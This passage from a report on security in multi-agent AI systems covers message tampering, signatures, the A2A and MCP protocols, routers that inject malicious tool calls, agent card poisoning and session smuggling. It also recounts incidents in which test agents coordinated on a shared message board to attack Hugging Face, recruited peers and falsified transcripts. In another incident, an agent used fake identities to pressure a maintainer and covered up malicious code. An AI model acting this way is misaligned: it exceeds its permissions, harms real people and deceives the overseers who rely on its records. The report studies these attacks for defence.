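Encryption moves the attacker closer to the second case, but the length of an encrypted message is usually still visible, and a reviewer that has found a fault may write a longer explanation than one that hasn't. To hide this difference, the software can pad all messages to the same length. It can also require four matching verdicts out of the full seven, so that the attacker can block a decision but can't reverse one.

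### Why the papers assume an unprotected network

If signatures would stop these attacks, the success rates apply only to systems without signatures. He and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to decentralised systems, whose agents run on different servers and communicate over networks open to eavesdropping. They cite a 2009 book on distributed-systems security for this, but don't examine a deployed network of agents. The defences they discuss include monitoring every message and restricting its format, but not signatures.

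*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* acknowledges that AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly pass messages within a program or between programs on one computer. An attacker who can change those messages has probably already broken into the computer, and could do more harm in other ways. The paper argues that distributed deployments will use network calls such as HTTP, often without strong authentication. The first defences it lists are authenticated transport and signed messages. These experiments can't show whether real agent protocols sign their messages.

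This weakness is common in the wider field. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) rated 85 papers on agent security for four qualities, each out of five. Real-world applicability scored lowest, averaging 2.9, while clarity of the threat model averaged 4.1.

The experiments are more useful for measuring what happens once a false message gets through. If AiTM works against a group of agents when the attacker intercepts messages on the network, the same text will also work when it arrives by another route, and cryptography doesn't block several of those routes.

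### What the attacker can still do

A relay that handles plain text can do everything a channel attacker can. Many systems pass messages through a router, message queue or gateway, and often encrypt each leg separately, so the relay decrypts each message, reads it and encrypts it again for the next leg. If the sending agent signs the message, the relay can't change it unnoticed, and if the agent also encrypts it for the final recipient, the relay can't read it. Neither measure helps when the relay's job is to change the text. For example, a manager that summarises seven reviewers' verdicts produces a new message that none of the reviewers has signed. The recipient could also ask for the signed originals, but it would then have to read all seven and check the summary against them.

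An attacker that breaks into the computer where an agent runs can sign messages with that agent's key. The signatures are valid, so the other agents have no cryptographic reason to reject the messages. This attacker counts as controlling a Byzantine agent rather than as an attacker on the channel.

Tampering can also happen before anything is signed. Fastowski and colleagues describe services that sign the model's answers but not the users' questions. An attacker who alters the question, for example through a browser extension or a proxy, gets the model to give a false answer, which the service then signs.

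Finally, a malicious participant can sign its own lies, and the signature doesn't make them less persuasive. But signing makes it harder for the participant to tell different agents different things. If it sends a signed "safe" to three reviewers and a signed "unsafe" to three others for the same task and round, anyone who holds one of each can prove to everyone else that the sender cheated.

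## Deployed systems and reported incidents

An attacker can rewrite agents' messages only if it can access them in a form it can read and change. In a deployed system, this depends on the protocol that carries the messages and on whose computers they pass through.

### What the protocols require

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different owners send each other tasks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Both specifications distinguish what software must do from what it should or may do.

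Under the A2A Protocol, a server must authenticate every incoming request. The client proves its identity with credentials, such as a key or token, obtained outside the protocol. Production systems must use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, according to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0. Clients should also check the server's certificate to confirm that they have reached the right server. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The owner may sign this card, and clients should verify the signature, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

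The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional. Software that supports authorization over HTTP should follow the specification's rules, while programs that communicate through standard input and output, usually on one computer, should take their credentials from the local environment. Descope, which sells login software, notes that a 2026 revision requires some measures that Descope had previously only recommended, so a developer's obligations depend on the revision.

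| Measure | Protocol | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Server authenticates every request | A2A | Required |
| HTTPS | A2A | Required in production |
| Client checks the server's certificate | A2A | Recommended |
| Owner signs the agent card | A2A | Optional |
| Client verifies a signed card | A2A | Recommended |
| Authorization | MCP, November 2025 | Optional |

A2A requires a server to authenticate its callers but only recommends that a client verify the server's identity. If a client skips that check, an attacker on the network can pose as the server, and the client's encrypted HTTPS connection will be with the attacker.

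The optional signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't cover the messages that the agents exchange afterwards. HTTPS protects those messages, but not from a gateway that decrypts them on the way. A system can therefore meet all the A2A requirements in the table and still be open to attacks like AiTM and MAST, unless its developers also sign the messages.

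These are rules for software that claims to follow the protocols. They don't tell us how many operators have switched the protections on.

### Services that relay model requests

Agents also exchange messages with the companies that run their language models, and many do so through a third-party router, which offers several companies' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The router checks the customer's credential, forwards the request under one of its own accounts with the model provider, and passes the response back. By design, the router holds the full text of the prompt, the response and everything the agent's tools send or return during this process.

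The response may include tool calls, which are commands that the agent's software carries out. If the router changes a tool call, the agent carries out the changed version. A coding agent typically runs these commands on the developer's machine with the developer's authority.

A malicious router operator is a channel attacker on the link between an agent and its model. If all seven reviewers on the panel use the same router, the operator can write all seven verdicts. Signatures between the reviewers don't help, because the operator tampers with the responses before the reviewers sign. The operator also sees each response before the agent does, so it can rush without extra effort. One small obstacle is that providers often send a response piece by piece. To read the whole response before changing its beginning, the operator must hold it back, which may cause a noticeable delay.

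Some API routers tamper with traffic. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers. Nine of them (2.1%) injected malicious tool calls, and 18 (4.2%) abused credentials that passed through them. Two used "adaptive evasion", which means avoiding detection, not choosing which agents to take over. These are percentages of routers, not requests, and one popular router may carry more traffic than hundreds of small ones.

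They may also be too low, because a router that misbehaves selectively can pass a test. Suppose a router changes one response in 200, chosen at random. A researcher who sends it 50 requests will see nothing wrong 78% of the time. If the router instead tampers only with responses to coding agents that run commands without asking, a researcher who sends ordinary questions will never catch it.

Other abuses don't show up in a relay's responses. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tests relays by inspecting the returned content, checking whether tool calls stay within the permissions in the request, and comparing the reported usage with that of an official service. It doesn't test whether relays store conversations or misuse customers' keys, since a relay can do either and still return correct answers. It also doesn't test the security of the relay's own software. It gives the example of a vulnerability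 in LiteLLM, a program for relaying requests, that could expose credentials even if the operator was honest. The attacker may therefore be an outsider who has broken into the relay.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* examines four kinds of tampering, which differ in how closely the result resembles a normal response. A router can:

- replace the response
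- add something to the end of it
- have a language model polish the addition
- polish it and also match the statistical pattern of normal responses

The first two can use text written in advance, but blending an addition into a particular response requires reading that response. In the channel experiments, too, reading seemed to help most with avoiding detection. Reading probably matters less when an agent runs tool calls without human approval, because no person is watching for a clumsy addition.

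### A remote agent that converses and one that doesn't

An attacker doesn't need to control the channel if its target works with the attacker's agent. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a proof-of-concept attack of this kind, which it calls agent session smuggling, over A2A. According to HEAL Security, the client was a financial assistant and the malicious remote agent was a research assistant. One scenario involved leaking sensitive information.

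Unit 42 considers a rogue agent a particularly dynamic threat because it can hold a conversation, change its strategy and build false trust over several interactions. Such an agent is both a multi-turn attacker and a static adversary. A2A suits the attack because it preserves conversation state, which MCP largely does not.

The demonstration shows that a remote agent can use its target's replies, but not that it needs them. An attacker that wants to steal information has to receive the reply that contains it, but the earlier replies may or may not help it decide what to ask next. Researchers could test whether they do by using a fixed list of questions.

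The attack exploits the trust that agents place in their collaborators. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself, and the attack would work over any protocol that retains earlier messages. Unit 42 recommends that a person approve critical actions and that clients verify remote agents, for example through signed cards. Signed cards can expose an impostor but don't help if the attacker owns the genuine agent.

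Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates a supply-chain attack that uses fixed text. The attacker offers a remote agent whose agent card contains hidden instructions. When the host agent chooses an agent for a task, its software places the card in its language model's context. The model may then follow the instructions as if they came from its owner.

This is again a demonstration by a company that sells testing products, but it shows that an attacker can write this text before knowing anything about the task and doesn't need to see any replies for it to work. Signing the card wouldn't stop the attack, because the card's owner wrote the malicious text. To stop it, the host's software would have to keep text from cards strictly separate from instructions.

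### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same package store, Artifactory, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for others to find.

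METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

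The message board undermines the common assumption that a system's layout keeps its agents isolated. A managed panel like that of Wang and colleagues hides the honest answers from a malicious reviewer only if reviewers cannot read what others write elsewhere. A shared package store broke the isolation here, and a shared cache or folder could do the same on a panel.

### Reading posts and then joining the attack

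In METR's account, many agents changed what they were doing after reading a post. On July 9, one agent asked the board for Hugging Face credentials. The next morning, agent 38148c found and posted working ones. Early on July 11, agent 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it. A third agent saw the news, dropped its earlier project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. The share of agents on the board that took part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

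The agents mainly hoped to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They could already calculate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check. This mistaken belief spread through the messages the agents read from one another, along with the useful discoveries.

METR used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group (an agent could fall into several categories). Most therefore seem to have joined because of what they expected to find, not because another agent ordered them to. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The spread also differed from that of a self-copying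 prompt because a post didn't have to tell its readers to repeat it.

The misbehaving agents mostly read one another's posts on the board, which let them share discoveries that few of them could have made alone. This isn't quite rushing, because the board had no rounds and the agents weren't reading honest votes in order to beat them. The discoveries also didn't have to be shared in real time. Once an agent had packaged a method in a file, another agent could have used that file if it had held a copy from the start.

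Some of the projects did require other agents to be running and reading the board. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scorer running. Several agents left behind small programs to post information about the scorer to the board after the agents had stopped. METR concludes that agents working alone couldn't have run some of these experiments.

When Hugging Face's systems rejected an upload or blocked a connection, the agents looked for a way around it. This is multi-turn behaviour towards the target, although the examples METR saw were mostly short-sighted reactions to each obstacle.

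### Recruiters, vetoes and false names

The 700 agents don't match the usual picture of an adaptive adversary because no attacker chose them, but the recruiters on the board came closer. A coordinating agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], assigned some agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. These recruiters chose their targets during the run and used what they had learned about them.

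The recruiters also adjusted to replies. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent had no chance of a valid score anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have given in, though METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. An adaptive adversary in a proof takes over honest agents, but the agents in these exchanges were already helping others to cheat when the recruiters gained more control over them.

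Replies could also stop an action. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Another agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none, though hardly any agent could have read the announcement in that time.

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On July 13, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered something it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. No outside authority confirmed which key belonged to which agent, so a signature proved only that the message came from whoever had first published that key. At least one agent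 seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Nobody appears to have removed a post from the board after it went up. METR saw agents try to edit or delete posts, but saw none succeed. By July 13, however, some agents had administrator credentials for the package store, which might have let them remove posts.

Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, which list the commands an agent runs and the results it gets. An overseer may rely on a transcript to judge what an agent did, but these agents learned to make it show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained such entries. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A threat model that relies on monitoring should therefore assume that a Byzantine agent may be able to alter the transcript.

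METR's evidence has gaps too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They sometimes found its errors only after a while and expect that others remain.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in its own tests had targeted real people. AISI had asked the agents to solve security challenges on simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

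In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the change.

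AISI doesn't specify in its summary whether this pressure depended on the maintainer's replies. The agent could have prepared a false endorsement before the maintainer replied, or it could have read each objection and tailored the next message to it. Determining which happened would require the full exchange in order, with the agent's reasoning before each message.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a separate GitHub user flagged the code as malicious, which prompted the agent's clearest reaction to a live message. The agent denied any wrongdoing, then replaced the malicious part with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. AISI adds that the agent considered continuing under a new identity. The agent could have planned to swap the code at a set time, but it could hardly have answered the accusation without reading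 it. The cover-up therefore depended on reading messages, but it remains unclear whether the original pressure did too.

The fake accounts also make any count of malicious participants unreliable, since two endorsements that appear independent may come from the same attacker.

Other actions in the same set of runs needed no replies. An agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. In another case, an agent publicly offered to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and gave directions for reusing accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. The text was fixed by then, and the agent that wrote it didn't have to be present.

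It's also unclear whether the main agent was Byzantine or honest but mistaken. AISI had given it internet access and hadn't told it to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. iTnews reports that the agent judged in its recorded reasoning that GitHub was probably real. Even so, the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Clearer instructions may help prevent such incidents with an honest agent but can't be relied on with a Byzantine one.

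### Who, when and what in each case

The table lists what each attacker controlled and what it could read before acting. The last column gives the evidence that the attack depended on what the attacker read.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Who | When | What | Did it need to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious routers | Tests of live services | The operator, in place before the run | Reads each response before the agent does | Requests, responses and tool calls | Not to insert a fixed command, but yes to blend it in |
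| Agent card poisoning | Demonstration | One remote agent, fixed in advance | Reads nothing | The text of its own card | No |
| Agent session smuggling | Demonstration | One remote agent, fixed in advance | Reads the client's earlier replies | Its own messages | Possible but not tested |
| Hugging Face | Incident during a test | About 700 agents, most of which joined during the run | Read earlier posts and the target's responses | Their own actions, posts under any name, and parts of some transcripts | Yes, to share discoveries and recruit |
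| AISI, main case | Incident during a test | One agent with several fake identities | Read public comments | Its own code and comments | Yes for the cover-up, unknown for the pressure |

None of these attackers acted as a rushing adversary, which waits for a round of honest votes before casting its own. This may reflect the systems more than the attackers, because none of these cases involved a voting panel.

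### Why the cases don't give a rate

Two incidents, a study of routers and two demonstrations can't show how often attacks on groups of agents occur. They also can't show which kind is most common, because some kinds are much easier to detect than others.

AISI noticed its incident because an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. At OpenAI, agents overloaded the package store in early July and caused it to fail, which prompted a security investigation before the Hugging Face attack began. Quieter agents might have gone unnoticed in both places. If two kinds of attack were equally common, but operators detected half of the first kind and one in twenty of the second, the public record would contain ten times as many of the first. An attacker that only reads data, such as a router that stores conversations, may leave no trace.

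Detection also depends on whether anyone follows up on warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the agents' first unexpected messages through the package store to May. It also concedes there that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Both incidents began in tests of hacking ability, not as attacks by outsiders. Some safety filters were switched off, and the tasks were sometimes impossible or seemed so to the agents. The incidents show what agents can do under those conditions. They do not show how attackers behave in practice, since an outside attacker would have its own goals and would probably choose its targets more carefully.

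Even within AISI's tests, the proportions are hard to interpret. Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs (8%). The figures imply that these were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs weren't independent, because some later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. Repeating the tests without the material left by earlier agents might give a much lower proportion.

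Better records would at least show which attacks depended on what the agents had read. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events. It could check its method against exact times for only 20 actions. If operators logged what each agent had read before each action, investigators could replay an incident with some of the messages removed and see whether the agents still did the same thing.
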